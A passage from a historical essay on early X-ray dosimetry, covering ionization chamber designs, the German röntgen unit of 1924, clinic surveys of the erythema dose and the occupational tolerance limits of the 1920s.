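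Their replacement was a small cylinder of buffalo horn with walls about 0.8 mm thick, coated inside with graphite to conduct electricity. Its interior was 10 mm wide and 20 mm long, and its graphite electrode was 2 mm thick. They also made two aluminium versions, a sturdy one with 2 mm walls for use in body cavities and one with 0.1 mm walls for measurements at the surface.

Graphite gives off secondary radiation too. Krönig and Friedrich argued that this did no harm, because the amount was proportional to the radiation that the carbon absorbed, and therefore to what living tissue absorbed. By their argument, part of the signal could come from the wall as long as the wall responded to hardness in the same way as the patient.

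They measured how long the rays took to discharge the system by a known amount. A plain cylinder with the dimensions of the horn chamber holds about 1.5 cubic centimetres of air. Suppose the system has a capacity of 10 cm and its voltage falls from 300 to 270. A drop of 30 volts is a tenth of an electrostatic unit of voltage, so the ions have carried 10 × 0.1 = 1 e.s.u. of charge. One e.s.u. in 1.5 cubic centimetres is a dose of about 0.67 *e*. If the discharge takes 20 seconds, the beam delivers 2 *e* per minute.

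The chamber was supposed to give readings proportional to the biological effect of the rays, whatever their hardness. By 1920 Küpferle and Seemann had concluded that a horn chamber lined with graphite largely did so. This is plausible, since carbon is much closer to flesh than lead or silver. But Krönig and Friedrich had defined "biological effect" loosely and mixed physical and biological methods, so it is hard to judge how accurate the proportionality was.

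## Chamber errors and the German unit of 1924

Krönig and Friedrich's horn chamber and a large chamber with metal plates could give different doses in the same beam, even with perfect electrometers. A real chamber missed some of the charge the rays released in its air and collected some from elsewhere. The fast electrons that X-rays knock out of atoms caused both errors.

### Lost ions and extra electrons

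These electrons produce nearly all the ions, over a path that can be much longer than a small chamber. *The PTB free-air ionization chambers* (Büermann, 2022), a technical report on Germany's present standards, gives a path of about 9 cm in air for an electron with an energy of 80,000 electronvolts (the energy it would gain from 80,000 volts). The electron spends about 34 electronvolts on each pair of ions, so it can produce some 2,350 pairs. If it starts in the middle of a chamber 1 cm wide, it usually hits the wall after producing fewer than a tenth of them. The electrometer never registers the rest, so the reading is too low.

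August Herweg showed in 1906 how large this loss could be. He applied a magnetic field to an ionization chamber. The field bent the electrons' paths into loops and kept them in the air for longer, and in some cases the ionization more than doubled. The field could not have made the X-rays release more electrons, so the extra ions must have come from electrons that would otherwise have hit the walls sooner.

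Around 1919 the German doctor Hermann Holthusen described a simpler demonstration. He kept the beam and the irradiated air the same but narrowed the chamber around them. The ionization fell, although the rays still released the same number of electrons.

The walls also caused an error in the opposite direction by adding electrons. How many they added depended on the wall material and the hardness of the rays. For soft rays, absorption per gram rises roughly with the cube of the atomic number, which is the number of electrons in an atom. Air behaves like an element with an atomic number of about 7.8, so a gram of carbon (6) absorbs a little less than half as much as a gram of air, and a gram of aluminium (13) more than four times as much. With hard rays, all three absorb nearly the same amount. An aluminium wall can therefore release far too many electrons in a soft beam and about the right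 number in a hard one.

A metal chamber could show the correct dose by accident if electrons from its walls made up for the ions it missed, but the reading would be wrong as soon as the doctor changed the filter.

Holthusen's conditions for a correct measurement covered both errors, as well as the ions that neutralise each other before reaching an electrode:

- The chamber must collect all the ions before they can recombine.
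- It must be so large that the electrons released by the X-rays do not reach its walls.
- Only electrons released from air may contribute to the reading.

His own chamber was a metal cylinder with an aluminium rod, 2 mm thick, along its axis. The beam entered and left through windows of waxed paper without touching the rod or the cylinder. A 2 mm layer of lead kept out other rays. He thought a cylinder 20 cm wide and 25 cm long would be enough for rays with a half-value layer of up to 15 mm of aluminium.

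Holthusen's dimensions were reasonable, although they seem small beside the electron range given in a 1920 patent by the electrical company Siemens & Halske, which was up to 70 cm for a tube at 260,000 volts. Few electrons travel that far, because most of those released by hard rays receive only part of the ray's energy. *Design of Free-Air Ionization Chambers*, a 1957 handbook from the National Bureau of Standards, the American national measurement laboratory, contains later measurements for a filtered beam at 250,000 volts. Only about 2 per cent of the ionization occurred more than 5.8 cm from the beam, and less than 1 per cent more than 10 cm away. Holthusen's beam, however, ran to one side of the rod and so was closer to the wall on that side.

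His results also exposed a gap in the Freiburg definition, because the electrons released in a cubic centimetre of air produce most of their ions outside that volume.

### The free-air chamber

A free-air chamber avoids both errors by keeping the beam and its electrons away from the walls. It is a more exact version of Perrin's two plates. A narrow beam enters a shielded box through a round hole, usually about 1 cm across, in a thick metal disc. The beam passes between two parallel plates without touching either. One plate carries a high voltage. The other is divided by narrow gaps into a central collector, connected to the electrometer, and a guard plate on each side.

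Without the guards, nobody could say exactly how much air the collector draws its ions from. Ions move straight across between the centres of two large plates, but the electric field bulges outwards near the edges. Guards at the same voltage as the collector shift this bulge to their own outer edges, so the ions opposite the collector travel straight to it. The collector then receives the ions from a length of the beam equal to its own length plus half the gap between it and the guard at each end.

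Electrons still cross the ends of this slice. Some start inside it and produce ions beyond the end, where a guard collects them. Others start in the neighbouring air and produce ions inside. If there is enough irradiated air on both sides, the losses and gains balance, which physicists call electronic equilibrium. Losses towards the plates are not balanced, because the beam does not reach them and no electrons come back from there. The plates must therefore be far enough apart for the electrons to stop in the air.

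The volume in the calculation is the area of the hole times the length of the slice, even though the beam is wider by the time it reaches the collector. This works because a beam that has spread over twice the area is half as strong, so it releases the same number of electrons per centimetre of its path. The result is the dose at the hole, after correction for the rays that the air absorbs on the way to the collector. For a soft beam from a tube at 25,000 volts, Büermann's correction is about 3 per cent over less than 10 cm of air.

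If *Q* is the charge collected, *A* the area of the hole, *L* the length of the slice and *ρ* the density of the air, the chamber measures

charge per gram = *Q* / *m*, where *m* = *ρ* × *A* × *L*.

The German unit of 1924 is 1 e.s.u. in the mass of air that fills 1 cubic centimetre at 18 °C and 760 mm of mercury, about 1.213 milligrams. To obtain the dose in this unit, the user can convert the volume of the slice to what the same air would occupy under those conditions:

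*V*₀ = *A* × *L* × (291 / *T*) × (*P* / 760),

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and *P* the pressure in millimetres of mercury. The dose is then *Q* / *V*₀.

One of the German chambers that Büermann describes can be set up with a hole 1 cm across and a slice 5 cm long, which gives a volume of 3.93 cubic centimetres. Suppose the room is at 22 °C and 745 mm, and the chamber collects 38 e.s.u. in a minute. Then

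*V*₀ = 3.93 × (291 / 295) × (745 / 760) = 3.80 cubic centimetres,

and the dose is 38 / 3.80 = 10 R. In terms of mass, the slice holds 4.61 milligrams of air, so the charge is 8.24 e.s.u. per milligram, and 1 R is 0.824 e.s.u. per milligram. (The example leaves out the correction for absorption in the air.)

Ignoring air temperature and pressure would give 38 / 3.93 = 9.67 R, which is 3 per cent too low. At 1,500 metres above sea level, where the pressure is about 635 mm, the same omission would make the calculated dose about a sixth too low.

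The current in this example is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ ampere. A good way to measure it is to cancel the arriving charge with a known opposite charge from a capacitor, so that the electrometer stays at zero. The measurement then does not depend on the accuracy of the electrometer's scale, and the collector stays at the same voltage as the guards.

Small faults in construction could still affect the result. The National Bureau of Standards handbook reports that the reading changed by about 0.1 per cent if the collector was 0.025 mm out of line with the guards. Tilting the hole by 1.4 degrees cut the radiation through it by about 2 per cent. With all these details controlled, the probable error was about 0.5 per cent.

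Early chambers were much less accurate. *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (National Bureau of Standards, 1981), a history by the physicist Lauriston Taylor, reports that the design of Duane's free-air chamber at Harvard made it read 10 to 15 per cent too low. Duane admitted the beam through a large rectangular opening. Taylor's group tried a rectangular opening of 1 by 5 cm, but it introduced errors that they could not evaluate. Behnken and Glasser, among others, had already changed to round beams about 1 cm across.

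### Behnken's compressed-air chamber

A free-air chamber for hard rays was too large for most clinics. It also needed a higher voltage to reach saturation, and its size made a uniform electric field harder to produce.

The Siemens & Halske patent of 1920 described a way to make the chamber smaller. An electron's range depends on how much air it passes through, so at six times the pressure it travels a sixth as far, less than 12 cm instead of 70 cm. In the patented chamber, the user let in compressed air through a tap and read the pressure from a thread of mercury in a fine glass tube. The user could therefore adjust the pressure to suit the hardness of the rays, although the patent did not specify which pressure to choose.

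Hermann Behnken built a chamber on the same principle at the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt (PTR), Germany's national measurement institute in Berlin. He intended it as a standard for calibrating other instruments. The chamber was lined with graphite-coated paper, held air at 6 atmospheres, and had a measuring electrode between two guard electrodes. He passed the ionization current through a known resistance and measured the voltage across it.

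In 1924 Behnken published a detailed study of the chamber's errors, which was unusual at the time. The share of the reading that came from the walls fell almost linearly as the pressure rose. With the paper lining, scattered rays caused an error of less than 0.5 per cent. For hard rays he considered the results "absolutely correct" from 8 atmospheres upwards. For extremely soft rays, 8 atmospheres was too high, because the dense air noticeably weakened the beam before it reached the far end of the chamber. He concluded that the chamber could make absolute measurements of the kinds of X-rays he had used, without comparison with another dose meter.

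But the compressed air caused another error, which Behnken had not allowed for. An electron leaves ions in a thin column along its path, and in dense air they are so close together that many recombine before the electric field can separate them. Taylor writes that Behnken soon realised this, and that the readings had been up to 15 per cent too low.

Weakening the beam does not reveal this loss, because the ions in a single electron's column stay just as close together, even though ions from different electrons meet less often. Physicists have to vary the voltage and extrapolate, much as Langevin had done. Büermann still uses this method at PTB, the PTR's successor. In one of PTB's chambers, at ordinary pressure, the correction for recombination within columns is only about 0.05 per cent.

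### Small chambers with walls like air

These chambers were too large to go inside a patient. To measure inside body cavities, doctors needed a chamber about the size and shape of a thimble, and its walls would inevitably stop some electrons and release others.

Grossmann had proposed a remedy in 1914–15. He argued that only materials lighter than aluminium were suitable for measuring soft-tissue dose, because their absorption changed smoothly and proportionally as the rays became harder. A 1917 patent by Reiniger, Gebbert & Schall accordingly recommended materials chemically similar to living tissue. One version was a capsule of buffalo horn coated with graphite. Krönig and Friedrich described a very similar capsule a year later without mentioning the patent. Another version had a spiral of thin wire inside a glass capsule. A stiffer wire frame could support a rubber wall. Over the next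 few years researchers also tried celluloid, ivory, gelatine, wood, pressboard and cardboard tubes.

In the early 1920s, designers began to aim for chamber walls that resembled air instead of tissue. A wall that absorbs X-rays in the same way as air, gram for gram, acts as a compressed layer of the air that would otherwise surround the chamber. It stops electrons coming from inside the chamber but releases about as many into it, the same balance that occurs at the ends of the slice in a free-air chamber. The wall can be thin because a solid with the density of water is about 830 times as dense as air, so less than 1 mm of it can replace 70 cm of air.

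Hugo Fricke and Otto Glasser, working in Cleveland, described the best-known chamber of this kind in 1925. They chose wall materials with the same effective atomic number as air. The effective atomic number of a mixture is the atomic number of a single element that would absorb X-rays in the same way. In 1926 an American committee to which Glasser belonged warned that commercial graphite, horn, ivory and paper varied in purity, so two chambers of supposedly the same material could behave differently.

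Even the lead to the electrometer needed care, because a wire in a hollow metal tube acts as an ionization chamber if stray X-rays reach it. Fricke and Glasser ran the wire through an aluminium tube and filled the tube with wax. The National Bureau of Standards found that the wax soaked up charge and released it later, which caused false readings. Krönig and Friedrich had already described the same effect in chamber insulation. If an instrument had been uncharged for a long time, some of its fresh charge crept into the insulator, and the doctor would give too small a dose.

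A small chamber with the right walls was convenient, but it could not establish the unit by itself, because its volume was difficult to measure exactly and its wall absorbed some of the very soft rays before they reached the air. It needed calibration against a large chamber, preferably for each hardness at which a doctor would use it. Behnken drew up a calibration chart for a small Siemens chamber, with separate curves for different filter thicknesses. He also suggested a simpler chart with three scales, so that a doctor who knew the filter and the reading could find the dose per second.

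Wilhelm Hammer, a physicist in Freiburg, made small chambers easier to use. In the dosimeter he presented in 1923, a charged metal leaf stood away from a charged plate connected to the chamber. As X-rays discharged the plate, the leaf moved towards an electrical contact. When it touched, a relay recharged the plate and advanced a counter by one. With Hammer's chamber, seven counts corresponded to 1 e.s.u. The doctor could set the device to ring a bell or switch off the tube at a chosen dose. The device did not correct errors in the chamber, so a badly calibrated chamber would switch off the tube at the wrong moment.

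### Küstner's standard instrument

Hans Küstner, a physicist at the surgical clinic in Göttingen, considered small chambers unreliable because their sensitivity changed with time. Many doctors assumed that the sensitivity was constant and adjusted the X-ray tube to match the chamber's readings. If the sensitivity had changed, they would be altering an exposure that was already correct.

They could not easily check the chamber with the tube either. Küstner found that changes in the mains voltage, the rectifier or the number of tubes in use could alter the measured dose by nearly 100 per cent, and that a tube's output also fell during long runs. He therefore wanted a large standard chamber against which every X-ray institute could compare its own small one.

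His first version, from 1924, was a carbon cylinder between 25 and 31 cm long, housed with the electrometer and battery in a wooden box with metal shielding. In 1925 he added a radioactive source behind a movable lead block, so that the user could check the chamber against radiation of constant strength. The 1926 version had a graphite-lined barrel 30 cm long and 15 cm wide, with a thin aluminium wire as its electrode. The radium source was now detachable and stayed in a lead container between measurements.

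Radium suited this purpose because half of it remains after about 1,600 years, so its radiation weakens by only about 0.04 per cent a year. The user timed how long the radium took to discharge the electrometer by a certain amount and then how long the X-rays took. The dose per minute was

*D* = *K* × (radium seconds / X-ray seconds),

where *K* was a constant supplied with the instrument.

If *K* is 5 R per minute, and the radium takes 60 seconds and the X-rays 12, the beam delivers 25 R per minute. On a day when thinner air slows both discharges by a tenth, the times are 66 and 13.2 seconds, and the answer is still 25. The comparison therefore made a separate correction for temperature and pressure unnecessary. It also cancelled slow changes in the electrometer that affected both measurements equally.

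Solomon in Paris had based his unit, the French R, on radium. Küstner used radium only to keep the instrument's readings steady, and the value of *K* still had to come from a chamber that measured the charge in a known amount of air.

### The German R

On 7 November 1923 the PTR announced a unit of dose and outlined a method of measuring it with compressed air. Earlier German efforts were aimed at comparing existing dose meters, but the PTR proposed the unit and a standard instrument together. It acknowledged Friedrich's unit as an important step, and Behnken at first kept the symbol *e*. He mainly criticized the Freiburg definition for ignoring the density of the air, which Villard's definition had included.

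Behnken and the standardization commission of the German Roentgen Society then agreed on the final wording. One röntgen, written R, was the dose from the X-ray energy that released 1 e.s.u. of charge in 1 cubic centimetre of air under a list of conditions, most of which addressed known errors.

| Part of the definition | What would otherwise go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Air at 18 °C and 760 mm of mercury | Warm or thin air contains fewer molecules, so the same beam releases less charge |
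| Full use of the electrons formed in the air | A small chamber stops electrons before they have produced all their ions |
| Wall effects excluded | Electrons from the walls add to the charge |
| Charge measured at saturation current | Ions recombine before they reach the electrodes |
| One electrostatic unit | A count of ions, like Szilard's, changes whenever physicists revise the charge of an ion |

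Behnken found that his chamber was losing ions and so did not meet the definition's condition of saturation. He had to correct the chamber, but because the definition did not name an instrument, he did not have to change the unit.

The energy arriving at the skin for one R varied with the hardness of the beam, although the definition's reference to "X-ray energy" could suggest that it was fixed. By Christen's rule, a hard beam has to bring more energy than a soft one to release the same charge in a thin layer of air. The definition also did not specify dry air, but this hardly mattered in practice, since Büermann's correction at 50 per cent humidity is only 0.2 per cent.

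Röntgen had died in February 1923, so it was natural to name the unit after him, but nobody knows who first suggested it. Küstner was already using "1 R" in early 1924, while Behnken was still writing "1 *e*" for the same quantity. Küstner had been preparing his own unit but gave it up in favour of Behnken's.

### A vote without minutes

The society's part is hard to trace. Küstner wrote that the society had assigned him the experimental work on standardization, and cited a page of its 1923 congress proceedings. The opening speeches on that page mention neither him nor standardization, and the rest of the volume records no such decision. The commission probably chose the name in the first months of 1924, but the society's journal, *Fortschritte auf dem Gebiete der Röntgenstrahlen*, did not report the choice that year.

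Küstner and Behnken spoke at the society's congress in April 1924, and Behnken read out the agreed definition. According to Haenisch's congress report in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* (1925), the members then voted unanimously to adopt the unit and use it in their publications.

The German proceedings print Behnken's lecture but not the vote. They omit other decisions too, so the gap is not suspicious in itself. The vote's absence from *Fortschritte* is stranger, since it did print the rules for working with X-rays that the society adopted on 28 April 1924. The society no longer has its minutes from these years, which were probably lost in the Second World War, and the German Röntgen Museum has no records of them either.

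The vote almost certainly took place. Haenisch reported it within about a year, and the commission's wording appears in Behnken's printed lecture. In 1926 the American committee attributed the unit to the German Roentgen Society and considered its definition the most exact available. But many doctors went on giving doses in HED in their clinics after the vote.

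## Clinic surveys of the erythema dose and the safety limits built on it

Doctors who still preferred the HED needed to know how many R it equaled. But the amount of radiation in one HED varied between clinics, and a physicist had found evidence of this two years before the German vote.

### Bachem's five clinics

In 1922 Albert Bachem, then working in Frankfurt, compared the skin doses of five clinics: one each in Bonn, Düsseldorf and Berlin, and the skin clinic and women's clinic in Frankfurt. Germany had no official electrical unit yet, so he used a ratio. He noted how long a clinic irradiated the skin to produce its HED or erythema, and how long the same beam took to discharge an electroscope. Then he calculated

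*K* = exposure time in minutes / discharge time in seconds.

If a beam discharges the electroscope in 10 seconds and the clinic irradiates for 30 minutes, *K* is 3. A beam half as strong takes 20 seconds to discharge the electroscope and 60 minutes to give the same dose, so *K* is still 3. If another clinic uses the first beam for only 21 minutes, its *K* is 2.1 and its patients receive 30 per cent less radiation. *K* therefore made doses comparable between clinics whose tubes had different outputs.

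*K* also depended on the hardness of the rays, so Bachem plotted it against a measure of how quickly each beam weakened in matter, for distances of 23, 30 and 40 cm between target and skin. Gleßmer-Junike quotes his comparison with the Bonn values:

| Clinic | Reaction | *K* compared with Bonn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frankfurt women's clinic | HED | About 30% lower |
| Frankfurt skin clinic | HED | About 20% lower |
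| Bonn | Normal erythema | – |
| Düsseldorf and Berlin | Stronger erythema | About 25% higher |

The highest dose was about 1.8 times the lowest (1.25 / 0.70). If a doctor in Berlin read a Frankfurt paper recommending one HED and gave his own erythema dose, his patient would have received 80 per cent more than the paper intended. Bachem thought the Düsseldorf and Berlin doses were already close to the most that skin could take.

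Some of the spread was due to differences in terminology, since the Frankfurt clinics were aiming for the HED and the others for an erythema. But even the two Frankfurt clinics' doses differed by about 14 per cent.

Bachem admitted that he had not allowed for the size of the irradiated area or its position on the body, both of which could affect the result. A large area, for example, scatters more rays back to the skin, so it reddens after a shorter exposure. Physicists in particular, but also some doctors, still used his figures to argue against measuring dose by skin reddening.

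### Grebe and Martius measure 27 machines

Leonhard Grebe and Heinrich Martius, of Bonn, published a much larger survey in 1924. They measured the HED at 14 German X-ray institutions, on 27 machines, most of them different from one another. Because doctors defined erythema in different ways, Grebe and Martius expected the doses to disagree, and they measured every beam with the same instrument to find out by how much.

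Grebe and Martius used an electroscope with a smaller ionization chamber than Bachem's. Bachem had needed a separate conversion factor for each hardness because his large chamber did not respond to mixtures of hard and soft rays as tissue does. Grebe and Martius considered their own readings independent of hardness and gave them in German R.

The doses ranged from roughly 300 to 1,100 R, with a mean of 580 R. The largest was 3.7 times the smallest, about twice Bachem's ratio. Some increase was to be expected, because a survey of more clinics is more likely to include unusual ones.

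The variation came from the therapists, because Grebe and Martius had measured the amount of radiation that each one regarded as an average erythema dose. They stressed that the variation did not reflect differences in how individual patients' skin reacted.

The 3.7-fold difference between clinics does not contradict the 10 to 15 per cent variation that Seitz and Wintz had found in healthy skin, since their figure came from a single clinic. If sensitivity varies by 15 per cent in either direction, the least sensitive patient needs about 1.35 times the dose of the most sensitive one (1.15 / 0.85), which is far less than the difference between clinics.

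The International Atomic Energy Agency's IAEA Bulletin later reported that estimates of dose from skin reactions differed by 200 or 300 per cent between observers, though a single observer could often repeat his own results to within 50 or even 25 per cent. A difference of 300 per cent is a factor of four, close to the range that Grebe and Martius found.

Differences of opinion may not explain the whole range, however. A clinic could have matched its dose to the skin once and then relied for years on a small chamber whose sensitivity had changed, the fault Küstner complained about. Two therapists could then agree on what a light-brown patch should look like and still give different doses. Grebe and Martius could not separate the effect of changed chambers from that of differing opinions, because they measured the radiation and did not compare the patches it produced.

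They proposed 600 R as an average erythema dose for practical use, rounding up from their mean of 580 R. They thought a round number was acceptable because skin reddened and browned over a wide range of doses, without sharp limits. Küstner later arrived at a similar average, 550 R, by sending a questionnaire to clinics that gave deep treatment.

The two averages agreed, but this was of little help to a doctor who wanted to use another clinic's results. Adopting 600 R would have doubled the dose at a clinic where the erythema dose was 300 R and cut it by almost half at one where it was 1,100 R. The proposal would have worked only if doctors had stopped judging the dose by skin reddening and set their machines by an ionization chamber, in which case they could simply have stated the dose in R.

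### Grebe's correction for scattered rays

Other researchers made similar measurements on a smaller scale, including Friedrich in Freiburg and Duane and Glasser in the United States. Their results for the erythema dose ranged from 170 to 1,800 R.

Grebe tried to explain this at the first International Congress of Radiology, in London in 1925. He said that Friedrich's value still had to be corrected for an error in the calculation, but he did not say what the error was. Friedrich's figure was probably the lowest, since Grebe's explanation for the American results only makes sense if those results were higher than his own.

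He blamed scattered radiation for the American results. A chamber hanging in open air does not measure the rays that a patient's tissue scatters back to the skin. Grebe and Martius had left these rays out, so for the same treatment their figures in R were smaller than those of someone who included them.

They estimated that scattered rays increased the total effect by between 50 and 100 per cent, and took 80 per cent as the average. Multiplying their results by 1.8 gives

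300 × 1.8 = 540 R and 1,100 × 1.8 = 1,980 R.

The American values fell within this new range, and Grebe considered the contradiction largely resolved.

The explanation makes physical sense, but the test was weak. A range of 540 to 1,980 R is so wide that most plausible results would fit into it. Multiplying every figure by 1.8 still leaves the largest 3.7 times the smallest, so a uniform correction for scattering cannot explain why the German clinics disagreed. Separate corrections for each clinic might have narrowed the range, because scattering depends on the size of the irradiated area.

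Present-day thresholds for skin reactions give a rough check on the corrected range. One German R corresponds to about 0.01 Gy in soft tissue, so the range runs from about 5.5 to 20 Gy, from just below ICRP's threshold for the main reddening to just above its threshold for raw, weeping skin. A clinic at the bottom of the range would rarely have seen the main reddening and may have been counting the early flush instead, while a clinic at the top would have risked seriously injuring some of its patients. Alternatively, the average correction of 1.8 may have been wrong for these two clinics.

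Instruments also contributed to the disagreement with the Americans. According to Gleßmer-Junike, the remaining differences disappeared after Behnken repaired the American apparatus.

### Safety limits for X-ray workers

Patients received an erythema dose in one or a few sittings. People who worked with the tubes received much smaller amounts every day for years. In the 1920s physicists and doctors began to express this exposure as a fraction of an erythema dose too, although the size of that dose was very uncertain.

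Earlier safety rules mostly concerned lead screens and working hours. In March 1921, after newspapers had reported the deaths of several well-known radiologists, Robert Knox, who had written the British textbook, called for a committee in a letter to *The Times*. By July, according to Lindell, the new committee had recommended a working day of no more than seven hours, Sundays and two half-days off each week, and a month's holiday a year. It advised spending the free days outdoors as much as possible. It also gave detailed advice on shielding but did not limit the dose.

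The idea of an exposure that people could tolerate was older, and the European Environment Agency credits it to William Rollins, a Boston dentist. According to the League of Nations report *Protective Measures against Dangers resulting from the Use of Radium* (1931), the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller was the first to give it a numerical value. Hermann Wintz, the report's main author, had defined the HED with Seitz eleven years earlier.

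In September 1924, Mutscheller proposed a "tolerance dose" of about one hundredth of an erythema dose a month to the American Roentgen Ray Society. He published the proposal in 1925. The limit was based on the dose he calculated that operators received at their usual positions in treatment and diagnostic installations then considered well designed and properly protected. For the calculation, he used new data on how well walls and screens absorbed X-rays.

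An operator working 200 hours a month would accumulate a full erythema dose in 20,000 hours, or about eight years of eight-hour days. Mutscheller assumed that such slow exposure was harmless. Wintz's report describes his evidence only as several "typically good installations", without giving the number of sites or staff.

The method let Mutscheller compare the radiation behind a screen with the radiation that reddened skin without knowing either amount in R. But the result was only a fraction of an erythema dose, so a hospital that wanted to check its own rooms had to decide how much radiation a whole erythema dose was.

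Two other proposals soon came close to Mutscheller's. Writing in 1925 about devices for protection against X-rays, Rolf Sievert, a physicist at the Radiumhemmet cancer clinic in Stockholm, concluded that a tenth of an erythema dose a year should not be dangerous. In 1928 the English radiologist Alfred Barclay and his assistant Sidney Cox estimated the tolerance dose at 0.08 of an erythema dose a year.

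| Proposal | Erythema doses per year | Reported evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutscheller, 1925 | 0.12 | Calculated exposures at several well-protected installations |
| Sievert, 1925 | 0.10 | Lindell mentions no group of workers |
| Barclay and Cox, 1928 | 0.08 | One reported case, followed for six years |

The person in Barclay and Cox's case had received 0.007 of an erythema dose a day for six years without apparent harm. That is 2.1 erythema doses over a year of 300 working days, about 26 times their proposed limit, so they evidently left a large safety margin. They needed a margin because one healthy person is very little evidence. Even if the same exposure injured half of all workers, this one would have had an even chance of escaping injury. Six years was also too short to rule out a cancer that might appear much later.

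Lindell finds the agreement between the three proposals surprising, because the authors apparently did not know of each other's work and all relied on very uncertain assumptions. The proposals may also agree less closely than they seem to. If Mutscheller's erythema dose was 300 R and Barclay and Cox's was 1,100 R, their yearly limits were 36 R and 88 R. Barclay and Cox's limit, though a smaller fraction of the erythema dose, would then have allowed more than twice as much radiation.

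Other estimates of a safe dose differed widely. Schechtmann wanted to limit exposure to 1 r a month, where r is the international roentgen of 1928, slightly smaller than the German R. He was concerned that staff also spent their days in air that the rays had ionized. From his own experience, Wintz considered safe a rate that adds up to about 860 r over 300 eight-hour days, some 70 times the yearly total under Schechtmann's limit. But in his recommendations he used a tenth of that rate, close to Mutscheller's value.

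A few researchers measured the radiation in clinics directly. Fricke and Beasley in Cleveland and Jacobson in New York found that staff received at most 24 R a year, about a third of Mutscheller's limit if an erythema dose is 600 R. They saw no changes in the blood, even in a radiologist who worked without a lead apron and received about 5 R an hour. However, normal blood at the time of the test did not rule out later disease.

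### From a hundredth of an erythema dose to 0.2 R a day

With the working value that Grebe and Martius had proposed, Mutscheller's limit becomes

600 R / 100 / 30 days = 0.2 R a day.

Wintz reached nearly the same result from Küstner's average of 550 R. One German R is 1.066 r, so this is about 590 r, which he rounded to 600. This made the limit 6 r a month, or 0.2 r a day over 30 calendar days and 0.24 r a day over 25 eight-hour working days.

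This calculation shows how much the answer depends on the erythema dose:

| Erythema dose | Limit per month | Limit per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 170 R, lowest published value | 1.7 R | 0.06 R |
| 300 R, lowest in Grebe and Martius's survey | 3 R | 0.10 R |
| 600 R, their working value | 6 R | 0.20 R |
| 1,100 R, highest in their survey | 11 R | 0.37 R |
| 1,800 R, highest published value | 18 R | 0.60 R |

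Strictly, the right value is the erythema dose Mutscheller used for comparison. The German average is only a substitute, and American measurements tended to be higher. If his erythema dose included scattered rays, applying Grebe's factor raises 600 R to 1,080 R and the daily limit to 0.36 R.

Radiologists founded the international protection committee, which later became ICRP, at Stockholm in 1928. Its first recommendations restricted working time to seven hours a day and five days a week, but set no numerical dose limit. This schedule came to about 150 hours a month, so at the same hourly exposure a worker would receive a quarter less than in Mutscheller's 200 hours. Like the British committee, it recommended a month's holiday and free days outdoors, because doctors hoped that rest and fresh air would make staff more resistant to illness.

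According to the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*, the committee set a tolerance dose of 0.2 R a day in 1934. Its American counterpart chose 0.1 R a day in 1936, and this limit later applied to Manhattan Project workers.

The American committee saw no important difference between the two limits apart from the method of measurement, although its figure was nominally twice as strict. Americans usually measured the dose in air. This was again the problem of scattered rays that Grebe had met in London. He estimated that scattering adds between 50 and 100 per cent, which would account for most or all of the difference.

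### Evidence for the limits

Wintz explained that reddened skin was a poor basis for a safety limit because staff receive their radiation slowly, and divided doses harm the skin less. At Erlangen, giving a fifth of the HED on each of five days had about 35 per cent less effect than giving the whole HED at once. He estimated that the skin could take about ten times as much if the exposure lasted years. By his estimate, even ten times Mutscheller's limit would never redden an operator's skin. He had also tried to produce chronic skin damage in mice by irradiating the same patch for an hour a day with 6 to 60 r, but saw no reaction even after a considerable time.

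If reddening had been the only danger, the limit would therefore have been very cautious. But Wintz also reported that workers in earlier, poorly protected clinics had received roughly a hundred times as much, and that their blood had changed while their skin remained unaffected. Skin damage, and in some cases cancer, followed only after years of still higher doses. An operator who watched his hands for redness could miss the earlier changes in his blood.

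Nobody could work out afterwards how much radiation had caused these injuries. Badly shielded tubes had left some parts of a room much more dangerous than others, and reliable measurements began only after protection had improved. Wintz also thought photographic developer, disinfectants and bad air had contributed to the damage. Mutscheller's approach avoided this problem by starting with well-protected clinics, but it could not show where harm began. If staff stay healthy at a hundredth of an erythema dose a month, the dangerous dose could be twice that or a hundred times that.

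"Healthy" also meant only that doctors could find nothing wrong. Wintz doubted that anyone could determine a dose with no effect on living cells, so he called a dose harmless if the available clinical examinations detected no change in the body. A better blood test could therefore lower the limit even if the radiation and its effects stayed the same.

The limit also had to be achievable. Wintz measured the radiation in his own treatment rooms and found it below his recommended rate everywhere, so he saw no technical reason to reject the standard.

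Uncertainty in the erythema dose had a limited effect on the construction of a room, because a hospital could allow for the most pessimistic value at modest cost. With a tube at 100,000 volts, an additional 0.7 mm of lead reduces the radiation to a tenth, and about 0.4 mm reduces it by a factor of 3.7, the whole range of Grebe and Martius's survey. For a tube at this voltage, running at 5 milliamperes and 1 metre away, Wintz recommended 1.5 mm in all.

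Poor shielding could cause much larger errors. Glocker and Reuss tested 1 mm of lead 30 cm from a tube running at 80,000 volts and 5 milliamperes, and the radiation behind it was 40 times the permissible amount. They acknowledged that diagnostic tubes ran for shorter periods than treatment tubes. The German rules allowed about ten times as much radiation for diagnostic work, but the measured amount was still four times the diagnostic limit.

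These calculations did not account for some effects of X-rays. In 1927 the geneticist Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause inherited mutations in fruit flies, but his finding did not influence protection rules until the 1950s. Lindell estimates that a tenth of an erythema dose a year corresponds to between 600 and 900 millisieverts. The sievert, named after Rolf Sievert, is the modern unit for the health risk from radiation. The present recommendation for workers is an average of 20 millisieverts a year, so by that estimate the limits of the 1920s were 30 to 45 times as high.

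Cancer among radiologists became clear only over decades. *Mortality of British radiologists* reports that 228 of 1,198 deaths were due to cancer. Radiologists who had entered the profession in the earlier periods were more likely to die of cancer than other doctors, but the increase was appreciably smaller than expected from their estimated radiation doses.

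## How the international committee chose the roentgen, 1925 to 1928

In the mid-1920s a dose of 600 R could be either of two very different amounts of radiation, because French and German doctors each had a unit called the röntgen. Iser Solomon, an assistant to the radiologist Antoine Béclère at the Saint-Antoine hospital in Paris, proposed the French unit in 1921, three years before the vote on the German one. He defined it as the quantity of X-rays that produces as much ionization as one gram of radium does in one second.

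The shared name was probably a coincidence. Behnken wrote in 1926 that Germany had been practically cut off from French publications, so hardly anyone there knew of Solomon's unit. Solomon likewise learned only after publishing that Bruno Winawer and S. Sachs, two physicists at the Veifa works in Frankfurt, had suggested a radium-based unit in 1915.

### A gram of radium for one second

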